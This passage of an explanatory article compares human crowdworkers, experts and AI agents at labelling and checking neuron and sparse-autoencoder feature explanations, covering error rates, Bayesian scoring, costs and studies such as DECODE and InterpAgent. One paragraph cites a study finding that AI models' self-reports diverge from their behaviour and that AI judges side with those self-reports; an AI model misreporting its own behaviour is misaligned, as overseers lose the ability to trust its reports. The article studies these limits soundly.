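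Lin's stated reason is a judgement about value, which he was well placed to make. He doesn't say that the players' explanations were bad or that too few people played. Money may also have contributed, since a three-month grant was about to run out when he released the full version, and the research platform then received a year of funding. He had originally hoped to use the players' explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately, much as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers trained Zoobot, but his history of the site doesn't mention any such model.

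### Contributing in 2026

Neuronpedia's users can still vote on explanations and add new ones, and the site may credit them by username. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million "community explanations" alongside its new collection of neurons. People probably didn't write most of these by hand, since the total is 130 times what the game collected and the site has long let visitors generate explanations with a model.

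The site now mostly asks the public for other kinds of help. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed several "opportunities to contribute" that don't necessarily require much experience. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models: one translates another model's activations into text, and the other translates the text back into activations. Lin and Chanin wanted people to design tests of its reliability, train new versions, and work out why it can sometimes label sparse autoencoder features without modification. Most of these tasks require programming, and none of them involves writing labels. Lin and Chanin also asked people not to paste the task into an AI model and submit the output.

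Circuit tracing is closer to the original idea. When Anthropic released its tracing tools to the public, it invited people to look for interesting circuits in attribution graphs that its own researchers hadn't analysed.

Outsiders have also contributed methods. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning. The tool analyzes attribution graphs with a technique that systems biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks. Lin and colleagues think AI agents are especially unlikely to try ideas borrowed from other fields, which gives people an edge "for now".

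## How reliable are paid crowdworkers at checking explanations?

Neuronpedia's players mostly wrote explanations, and an AI model scored them. Researchers who want people to do the scoring usually pay crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker reads an explanation, looks at some images and decides which ones fit it. In the most detailed study, crowdworkers were wrong about 23% of the time, too often for a simple vote to work when the concept is rare. The researchers got useful results by using an image-recognition model to select the images and contribute to the verdict, so it isn't obvious how much the people added.

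The main studies used vision models, whose neurons respond to images. They are only indirect evidence about labelling the features of language models.

### Why the strongest images aren't enough

In the usual study, raters see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. The explanation's score is the share of those images that fit it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures nothing but recall,

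recall = (activating images that fit the explanation) / (all activating images)

Their example is a neuron that activates on pets. Suppose the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the first three. The explanation "animal" gets perfect recall because all three activating images show animals. The other three images also fit "animal" but don't activate the neuron, and nobody asks the raters about them.

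Precision, the share of fitting images that activate the neuron, has the opposite weakness. "Dog" gets perfect precision although it misses the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these, so it penalises both mistakes:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
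| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for scoring methods. One randomly removes half of the "fits" marks from a correct explanation to imitate a label that is too narrow. The other adds marks to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 measures they tried, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed, as did correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used to score many of their explanations.

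The strongest examples also reveal nothing about weaker activations, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to other monuments.

### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understood a model's units without written explanations. A unit here is a neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

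The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The researchers had thought that a larger model's neurons might be easier to understand, because there might be enough of them for each concept to have its own.

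Even the 80% overstated how well people understood the units, because both new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations, performance dropped sharply. Units that people understood well in the easier version were not always understandable in the harder one. So people had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about the rest of its behaviour.

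People also got some of their answers right by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the easy task on two of the model types from the 2023 study, but replaced the nine strongest images with ones from the middle of the unit's range. These images contain almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have fallen to chance, or 50%. They still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out things the unit didn't respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher in 2023, but ViT-B/32 scored higher when the researchers measured each model from its own baseline.

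The 2023 experiment also shows how much crowd work researchers may have to throw away. Zimmermann and colleagues hired only experienced workers with good records, made them pass practice trials and included obvious questions to catch people who weren't paying attention. They still rejected 57,310 responses and kept about 76,000. About a fifth of the rejected responses were excluded only because the same person had taken part before, but more than a third of all responses failed for other reasons.

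Colin and colleagues designed a replacement task with no second image to rule out. They showed people on Prolific, another paid platform, nine images that strongly activated an SAE feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active, while others described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click scored between 71 and 86 across six vision models. This is decent evidence that people without special training can learn something about a feature from a few examples.

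Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. They were most confident when describing the features of the model DINOv2, which had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between descriptions. This comparison is between whole models rather than individual answers, but it is a reason not to give confident volunteers more weight without checking them.

### Scoring an explanation on every kind of image

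In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out to score written explanations on the full range of images, not just those that produce the strongest activations. The first version came out in 2025 and the final one in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Some of the figures changed a lot between versions.

Each worker saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images in which the concept was present. The worker didn't need to know anything about the neuron. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations,

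r = (A₁C₁ + A₂C₂ + … + A_N·C_N) / N

where N is the number of images, Aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and Cᵢ is the workers' verdict on whether the concept is there. Both are in standardised form, which means after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This is the same kind of correlation that scored Neuronpedia's players, but here people judge where the concept occurs, and the aim is to cover all the images. An explanation loses points if it fits many images that leave the neuron silent.

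The obvious problem is cost. The test set was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A task of 15 images cost $0.06, of which the worker got $0.05, so each rating cost $0.004. Three ratings of every image would therefore cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

### Rater error and rare concepts

Workers were less accurate than one might expect on such a simple task. The researchers showed them 600 images for each of ten neurons in ResNet-50, collected nine ratings per image, and checked the ratings against ImageNet's labels. *Beyond Top Activations* puts the workers' error rate at about 23%, while the 2025 version had put it at about 13%. Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous, so not every apparent error was the worker's fault.

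Either error rate is a serious problem when a concept is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept. A worker with a 23% error rate correctly marks 77 of them, but also wrongly marks 23% of the other 9,900, which is 2,277 images. Only about 3% of the worker's 2,354 marks are correct.

Majority voting helps, but not as much as one would hope. If the workers' errors are independent, the shares of positive verdicts that are right are:

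| Verdict | 13% error per worker | 23% error per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 6% | 3% |
| Majority of three | 17% | 6% |
| Majority of nine | 77% | 22% |

The arithmetic of voting is the same as in EyeWire. If each worker has a 23% error rate, a majority vote of nine workers is wrong on only 3.5% of images. Over 9,900 images, that still produces 346 false marks, compared with 97 true ones.

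Real concepts can be rarer than this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if a neuron responds to just one of them, its concept appears in roughly one image in a thousand. At that rate, only about one in 300 of a single worker's marks would be right.

These false marks lower the measured correlation. Suppose a neuron activates equally on all 100 images that contain a concept and on no others, and an explanation describes it perfectly. The true correlation is 1, but the measured correlation would be about 0.13 with one worker at a 23% error rate, and about 0.45 with a majority vote of nine workers. Someone reading the score would wrongly conclude that the explanation was bad.

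Assuming that workers' errors are independent is also generous, since some images are harder than others. The researchers fitted a second model to the workers' ratings, in which the error rate varies between combinations of image and concept. The average error rate in that model is still 23%, but the model implies that for about one combination in eight, most workers would give the wrong answer. Extra votes can't fix those cases, just as they couldn't fix the mistakes that EyeWire's novices shared.

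Better raters would help. The *Beyond Top Activations* supplement compares how consistently people answered, using Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The workers who rated the ten test neurons had a kappa of 0.395. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the same neurons and had a kappa of 0.774. In the main study the workers' kappa was lower still, at 0.274 for one model and 0.191 for the other. Part of that drop is probably due to the explanations, which were sometimes impossible to apply. One method occasionally produced "Undetermined Selectivity", and nobody can find that in a photograph.

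### Choosing which images to show

The researchers addressed cost first. A random sample of 180 images would contain about two examples of a concept that appears in 1 in 100 images, and usually none of a concept that appears in 1 in 1,000. Most of the money would go toward rating images that hardly affect the result.

Importance sampling is a standard statistical remedy. It picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Since the correlation is an average of the products AᵢCᵢ, the ideal is to pick each image with a probability proportional to the size of its product:

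qᵢ ∝ |Aᵢ · Cᵢ|

The activations are known in advance, but the workers' verdicts aren't. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text matches an image, to guess whether the concept was present. If sᵢ is the sampling probability based on SigLIP's guesses, the final probability was

qᵢ = 0.8 · sᵢ + 0.2 / N

so that 20% of the picks were completely random. To correct for the uneven sampling, each of the n chosen images counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked:

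r ≈ (1/n) · Σ AᵢCᵢ / (N·qᵢ)

An image that was 100 times as likely to come up as in a random sample gets a weight of 1/100. Drawing a share of the images at random keeps every weight at five or below. SigLIP sometimes misses an image that contains the concept, and without the random share, such an image might almost never come up and would get an enormous weight if it did.

This cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, according to the final version (the 2025 version claimed about 30). But the benefit depended heavily on whether SigLIP recognised the concept. SigLIP could identify the concept almost perfectly for about half of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, and for these, guided sampling of 180 images cut the average relative error of the correlation from 68% to 9%. For the roughly 10% of neurons where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was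 27% with either kind of sampling. Human judgement should be most valuable for these concepts, but guided sampling barely reduced its cost for them.

### Combining the ratings

For noisy ratings, the researchers replaced majority voting with Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, which is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, and updates it with each worker's answer. Suppose each worker has an error rate η, and k out of m workers say that the concept is present. Then

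odds after the ratings = prior odds × ((1 − η) / η)^(2k − m)

where the odds are the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it isn't. The exponent is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers. With an error rate of 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each "no" divides them by the same amount.

The simplest option is to use one prior for every image, and the researchers chose 5%. If two of three workers say "yes", the probability that the concept is present rises to only 15%. If all three say "yes", it rises to 66%. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite "yes", so the Bayesian method accounts much better for the fact that most images don't contain the concept. It also uses these probabilities directly in the correlation instead of rounding them to yes or no.

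The better option was to use SigLIP to set a different prior for each image. If SigLIP gives an image a 50% chance of containing the concept, two "yes" answers out of three raise that chance to 77%. If SigLIP gives it a 0.1% chance, three "yes" answers raise it to only about 4%, so SigLIP's estimate effectively outweighs a unanimous panel. That may well be right when the workers are wrong 23% of the time, but it means the final score isn't a purely human judgement.

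Bayesian combination reduced the number of ratings needed per image about threefold. Oikarinen and colleagues report a combined saving of about 40-fold, which cut the main study's estimated cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. The 2025 version had reported a much larger saving, from $108,000 to $720, for a design with fewer images and raters.

### Which explanations did best

The main study covered 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Five automated methods each explained every neuron, producing 1,000 explanations. For each explanation, three workers rated each of 180 images. The researchers had picked the five methods with a cheaper, fully automated test.

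Two of the methods, MAIA and DnD, used language models to write free-form descriptions, while the others chose a concept from a list. One of these others, Linear Explanations, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but the researchers limited it to a single concept to keep the comparison fair.

The average correlations were:

| Method | ResNet-50, same prior for every image | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior for every image | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
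|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so their descriptions were often too specific. Both could still describe individual neurons very well, and MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best explanation of one ResNet-50 neuron.

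Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than the table suggests. With the same prior for every image, the lead was not statistically significant in either model, and in ViT-B/16 it was tiny. It became large when SigLIP supplied the prior. But the winning version of Linear Explanations also used a SigLIP model to find its concepts, so the prior and the explanations may share some biases. Oikarinen and Weng also developed Linear Explanations, though they helped develop CLIP-Dissect and DnD too.

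A separate test of whether the explanations are useful in practice supports the ranking without using workers or the SigLIP prior. The researchers used the explanations from four of the methods (all except MAIA) to look for ResNet-50 neurons that could recognise classes from other image collections. For each new class, they took the neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name and measured how well its activations picked out images of that class. Linear Explanations found the best neurons in all three collections, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect in one was negligible (0.727 against 0.726, where 0.5 is chance).

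All the scores were low. Leftover rater noise may be part of the reason, but the neurons were also hard to describe. One ResNet-50 neuron activates on both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could score well. Some neurons in ViT-B/16 were much clearer, and one that seems to respond only to mountain goats and Alpine ibex had an explanation that scored above 0.5.

The language-model methods' poor results are weak evidence about current AI, because MAIA ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and DnD ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers also expect these methods to do better on SAE features, which are less polysemantic than neurons and easier to describe from the examples that activate them most strongly.

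### How much did the people add?

SigLIP could also do the whole evaluation by itself. In the test on ten neurons, the *Beyond Top Activations* supplement finds that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 human ratings per explanation combined with a SigLIP prior. Without that prior, it took about 800 human ratings to match SigLIP. The best choice therefore depends on the budget:

- below about 100 ratings per explanation, SigLIP alone
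- between about 100 and 1,000, people combined with SigLIP
- above about 1,000, people alone.

The main study collected 540 ratings per explanation, which is in the middle range. If the test is a fair guide, the workers' answers without the SigLIP prior were probably less accurate than SigLIP alone. SigLIP alone would also have picked the same winner for both models. The researchers still call human evaluation "the gold standard", and with enough ratings it was more accurate than SigLIP, but the $2,160 mostly bought a modest gain in accuracy and some reassurance that the automated ranking wasn't badly wrong.

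This comparison may be a little unfair to people. The test used clear ImageNet classes, which image-recognition models are good at. People might have a larger advantage on vaguer explanations such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but this is hard to test because those have no reliable set of correct answers. On the other hand, SigLIP is no longer the best available judge. Using its successor, SigLIP 2, as the source of the prior reduced the error by about another 10% in the same test.

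A volunteer project could copy much of this design. It could estimate each person's error rate from examples with known answers, then use the Bayesian formula to give careful volunteers more weight, much as EyeWire did with its most accurate players. Judging text would take longer, though, because volunteers would have to read each excerpt, whereas the workers spent about a second on each image.

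Mechanical Turk workers are not specialists, and the researchers warn that a crowd may favour simple descriptions over more complex ones that need specialist knowledge to judge. A worker can spot a dog but may not recognise a particular kind of security hole in computer code, and averaging answers from more workers who lack that knowledge won't help. The researchers suggest recruiting experts for such cases.

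The workers also judged only what activates a neuron and could not see how the neuron affects the model's output. The researchers say testing that effect would need a different method. A label for the Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" could pass every check in the study without mentioning "John".

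## What can people still add when AI models write the labels?

A small language model can label a feature for about a fiftieth of a cent, so people can't compete on price. Recent models also give much the same answers as people when asked which texts fit a label. The best evidence for keeping people involved is a study in which three experts recognised most of the features that had no coherent pattern, while a rule based on automated scores missed nearly all of them. But the experts' judgement was only reliable for features they had looked at themselves, about a hundred each.

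### How a model writes and tests a label

Automated interpretability still mostly follows OpenAI's 2023 method. One model, the explainer, writes an explanation of a feature, and another, the scorer, uses it to predict where the feature is active in new texts. Both can be copies of the same model.

In the version that EleutherAI released in 2024, the explainer gets excerpts with the active words marked. In one example the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good label would be something like "idioms". The scorer then uses the label in two tests. In detection, it gets five texts at a time and picks out those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, every text activates the feature, but some have the wrong words marked, and the scorer has to pick out the texts that are marked correctly. Detection mostly checks whether the label gets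 the subject right, and fuzzing should check whether it also identifies the right words. In practice the scorer was very bad at spotting the wrong marks, and EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard for it.

An explainer that saw only the examples with the strongest activations wrote labels that were too narrow. Human labellers have the same problem. The labels were more reliable when the examples covered the whole range of activations. This is an easy fix for a model, because reading a few dozen extra excerpts takes it almost no time.

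EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods, such as the one that scored Neuronpedia's players, would have cost about $200,000. One of the researchers explained 35 features by hand, and EleutherAI concluded that the models' explanations were similar to a person's. The sample was small, but it already suggested that people might not have much of an advantage.

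### Agents that run their own experiments

A label written in one go depends entirely on the excerpts the explainer is given. Newer systems use agents, AI models that can work in several steps and use tools. These agents test a label on new text and correct it.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent called InterpAgent. It starts with a possible explanation of a feature and writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model, records the activations and scores the explanation on seven measures. Then it writes a new explanation based on where the previous one did worst. If two very different explanations do about equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic.

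In one case, the first label for a feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent found that the feature actually responded to informal French. A person would probably have noticed straight away that the excerpts were in French, but the example shows an agent correcting a serious mistake without help.

It's less clear how often this happens. A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude figures are close to that and GPT-4o mini's is below it, so the results don't show that a typical refined label is better than the original.

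*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that also tests how a feature affects the model's output. To test the input side, DAFI writes texts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of texts in the first group that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't.

A falls if a label is too broad, because some of the texts it covers won't activate the feature, and B falls if the label is too narrow, because some of the supposed near misses will activate the feature. On 100 features, DAFI's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for those of an earlier agent called SAGE.

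To describe a feature's output, DAFI turns the feature up and records which words become more likely, a job that a crowd of readers couldn't do. Liu and colleagues studied 215 features for which both the input and output descriptions passed their tests, and in 70.7% of them the two descriptions had different meanings. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and, for no obvious reason, promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

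Tests that start from a label can miss inputs the label leaves out. The polysemantic neuron that responds to Korean text, academic citations and HTTP requests could pass with the label "Korean text", since Korean would activate it and texts in similar languages might not. The agent would have no reason to try an HTTP request. Detection can catch this kind of mistake because its texts come from the feature's real activations.

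### The price of a label

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of labelling 26 features with GPT-4o mini. A one-shot label cost $0.0002 and took about seven seconds. For each feature, InterpAgent made 13 calls to the model, took about three minutes and cost $0.0061. They estimate that InterpAgent would cost less than $0.13 per feature with GPT-5.4, a much more capable model. This is probably too low, because their estimate for GPT-4o mini, $0.002, is about a third of the cost they measured. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is too low by the same factor, the real cost would be around $0.40.

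More thorough work takes more tokens. DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, 45 times as many as InterpAgent. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that Liu and colleagues also tested on the job, used 13.3 million tokens per feature when they set no limit.

The best figures for human labour come from Kim and colleagues' study of their DECODE system, in which three experts took between 0.47 and 1.08 minutes per judgement. At 0.8 minutes each, one pass over sixty million features would take 800,000 hours, or 400 person-years, slightly less than the 500 person-years needed at one minute per feature.

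Even 400 person-years is about 12 times the 33 that went into proofreading FlyWire's connectome, and it would yield only one opinion per feature. At the $70 an hour the experts earned, the work would cost $56 million.

| Work done for each feature | Cost per feature | Cost for 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot label from GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $12,000 |
| InterpAgent label with GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $370,000 |
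| InterpAgent label with GPT-5.4 (estimates) | $0.12–0.41 | $7–24 million |
| Crowd check of an existing explanation | $0.72 | $43 million |
| One expert judgement of 0.8 minutes | $0.93 | $56 million |

The crowd figure comes from the 2025 design by Oikarinen and colleagues, whose final design cost three times as much. The figure isn't directly comparable with the cost of machine labels, because the crowdworkers judged explanations but didn't write them. Detection is a closer comparison, because it has a model make the same kind of judgement about a text. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, GPT-4o mini did this for about $0.000025 per text, while a crowdworker's verdict on one image cost $0.004, about 160 times as much.

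The table also shows that the cost gap narrows as the automated work gets better. An agent that uses a leading model may cost more than half as much as a crowd check, but it would still be better value if its explanations were good, because it writes the label as well as testing it.

### Do people and models agree?

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score explanations and tested whether people would give similar answers. Three annotators with high-school-level English each worked through 30 features. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's 450 predictions matched the model's.

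This is good evidence that ordinary readers and a small, cheap model do this task in much the same way. But a person and a model can both expect a text to activate a feature and both be wrong. The task was also fairly easy. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the feature responds to round things, and many of the texts that don't fit are about unrelated subjects such as traders and football coaches. People's and the model's scores for whole features agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.74. Each score was based on only 15 predictions, so one or two differences could change it noticeably.

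Liu and colleagues tested a harder judgement, whether an explanation makes sense of the link between what activates a feature and what the feature does. Two researchers with SAE experience rated 40 features without seeing the automated scores or each other's answers. The automated score matched one researcher's pass or fail decision on 95.0% of the features and the other's on 92.5%. The researchers agreed with each other on 92.5%, so on this question the model matched each researcher about as well as they matched each other. Because they were rating plausibility, this agreement doesn't show that the explanations were true.

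A label can also fit every excerpt and still mislead. For example, a feature labeled "harmful requests" may activate only on harmful requests but stay inactive on many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by having GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts in the style of each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

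To check that the new texts were similar enough, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 102 texts with the feature's real examples. The annotators didn't know which texts were real, which came from an unrelated feature and which had failed to activate the feature. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of the real ones. So the new texts were similar enough, and the features did fail to activate on texts they should have responded to.

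Having people check an automated test seems a very good use of human effort, because about a hundred judgements were enough for a test that then ran on thousands of features.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to put people back into the process. They took all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B and gave each feature three explanations from three different language models. Each explanation had three automated scores: detection, fuzzing and a measure of how close its meaning was to the activating texts. The experts' job was to decide whether the explanations were any good and, if they weren't, what had gone wrong. Every feature had to end up in one of five categories:

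- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept in an arbitrary way
- well explained
- missed syntax, where the explanations overlook a surface pattern such as a shared word ending
- missed context, where they overlook a shared topic or tone
- noisy activation, where the activating texts have no coherent pattern at all.

In a good example of the first kind, one expert found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The explanations of both features were accurate, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

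The experts all had research experience in interpretability. After a 30-minute tutorial, each spent about two hours making between 138 and 168 judgements, which settled the categories of 88, 85 and 106 features. A simple classifier trained on each expert's judgements then categorised all the features that expert hadn't settled.

Kim and colleagues compared the results with a rule that used only the automated scores and similar statistics. Their main measure was macro-F1. It averages the F1 scores of the five categories:

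macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + F1₃ + F1₄ + F1₅) / 5

Every category counts equally toward the score, however rare, so the two "missed" categories determined 40% of it even though they contained only 27 of the 233 test features.

| | Score rule | Individual experts, with their classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incoherent splitting found | 77% | 23–44% |
| Share of well-explained features found | 84% | 55–75% |
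| Share of noisy features found | 10% | 67–87% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.36 | 0.37–0.41 |

The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained, so anyone who relied on it would have trusted many meaningless labels. The experts caught most of these labels, but they also rejected many more good explanations than the rule did, so they did only slightly better overall.

The average for each expert combines two kinds of label with very different scores. The categories that experts assigned by hand scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, while those their classifiers assigned scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25. This isn't very surprising, because for single features the classifier was given only 11 numbers, such as the automated scores and how well the explanations agreed, and not the texts the expert had read. It also had very few examples to learn from. The successful proofreading software for connectomics learned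 from tens or hundreds of thousands of human decisions about the images themselves. DECODE's result therefore doesn't rule out training a good automatic judge of features, but training one would take far more human judgements than three people can make in an afternoon.

Combining the three experts gave a macro-F1 of 0.62, no better than the labels each expert had assigned by hand, and voting contributed little to that score. The test consisted of features that at least one expert had categorised, so together the three covered all of them and no longer needed the classifiers. Only 33 features had more than one expert label. Voting changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones.

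### How far to trust the comparison

The reference answers are the study's main weakness. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 each categorised the 233 features, and the author then chose the final answers with access to the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these answers reflect the author's reading of the categories and aren't independent ground truth. An expert who disagreed with the author counted as wrong. DECODE also deliberately showed the experts many ambiguous features, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been and probably made the classifiers look worse than they would on typical features.

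The automated baseline was weak too. It accepted any explanation whose average score was above 0.35, even though random guessing would score about 0.5. A stricter threshold would probably have caught more of the noisy features but rejected more good explanations. A better baseline would have been a strong language model that read the same texts and chose a category, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for the reference set. The Quantum Moves case is a good reason to make that comparison before concluding that people have a special talent for spotting noise.

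The finding is still worth taking seriously, because the three experts worked separately and all concluded that noise was the most common failure. With their classifiers' help, they put between 43% and 47% of all the features in that category. Those totals are rough because they rest mainly on the unreliable automatic labels, but if they are even close, a crowd that tried to explain every feature would waste a lot of its time on features that have no explanation.

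Kim and colleagues didn't test less experienced people, so it's unclear whether volunteers could do this job. The experts found the last stage, deciding what had gone wrong, the hardest, and their agreement was only moderate to substantial (a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66).

### Can a second model replace the human check?

Kim and colleagues argue for human checks on the grounds that the usual process is "self-referential", since language models both write the explanations and score them. If the explainer and the scorer make the same error, the wrong label passes. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the scorer normally catches 90% of those. If its errors are unrelated to the explainer's, 1% of all labels will be wrong and still pass. If half of the wrong labels come from errors that the scorer also makes, the figure rises to 5.5%, and adding more scorers that make the same errors cannot bring it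 below 5%.

Models share some biases, and using several AI judges doesn't remove those. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example from outside interpretability. AI judges and people rated the same samples of models' behaviour, and the AI judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-reports, while the human ratings didn't.

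An agent that predicts a text will activate a feature can check by running the text through the model being studied and measuring the activation, which makes the process less circular than it sounds. Language models can't change that result by agreeing with each other, but they still choose which texts to try, so a blind spot they share can leave a mistake untested.

Researchers can also use models from different developers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write explanations and test the other's. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat judgements that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had made. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions about output descriptions and 80.4% of those about the link between input and output, so they don't make all the same mistakes. Other checks don't need a second model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic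 Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes testing whether an explanation also fits unrelated features, which would expose many vague labels.

Varied models and direct experiments can probably supply much of the independence that Kim and colleagues want from people, and they will supply more of it as the models improve. People are still useful for finding out whether the automated checks share a mistake, because agreement between models can't show that.

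People only provide this independence if they form their own view before reading the machine's explanation. One of the DECODE experts read the machine explanations before the texts and later had to reverse three judgements as a result. The other two read the texts first and didn't have this problem. Their experience supports the Neuronpedia player who asked for the existing explanations to stay hidden.

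Sending people only the cases where models disagree would save effort, but not enough. If two models disagreed on 20% of sixty million features, one human judgement on each disputed feature would still take 80 person-years. This approach would also miss every mistake the models agreed on.

Checking a random sample is much more practical. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point, whether there are a million features or sixty million. At 0.8 minutes per judgement, three people could each check all 1,000 in about two working days. They would learn how common wrong labels are and which kinds of feature produce them, though they wouldn't find most of the wrong labels.

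## Is there a fixed map inside a model for a crowd to fill in?

A model has no single fixed map like the one FlyWire made of a fly's brain. Brain mappers have to find the wiring, while a model's developers already have every connection in a file but don't know what the connections are for. Volunteers would probably label SAE features, which change from one SAE to the next. A model's neurons stay the same whichever SAE is used, and several 2026 studies suggest that they are easier to describe than researchers had thought. This makes a lasting public catalogue more realistic. Circuits are harder to divide among volunteers, but experiments on the model can test claims about them.

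### Known wiring, unknown meaning

EyeWire's players had to find real boundaries between cells, so their answers could be right or wrong. A model's file already lists each neuron separately and gives each connection as a number, called a weight, so there are no such boundaries to find. Researchers can also record every activation and switch off any neuron. The skill that made EyeWire's players valuable therefore has no direct use in studying a model.

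Having all the weights still doesn't tell researchers what the model does with them. Suppose that one feature adds a direction d to the model's activations, and a later feature becomes active when the activations point in a direction e. In simplified form, the weight between the two features is

V = d · e

which is large when the directions overlap. Millions of features share a limited space, so many of them overlap by accident. Two features can have a large weight between them even if no text ever activates both. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

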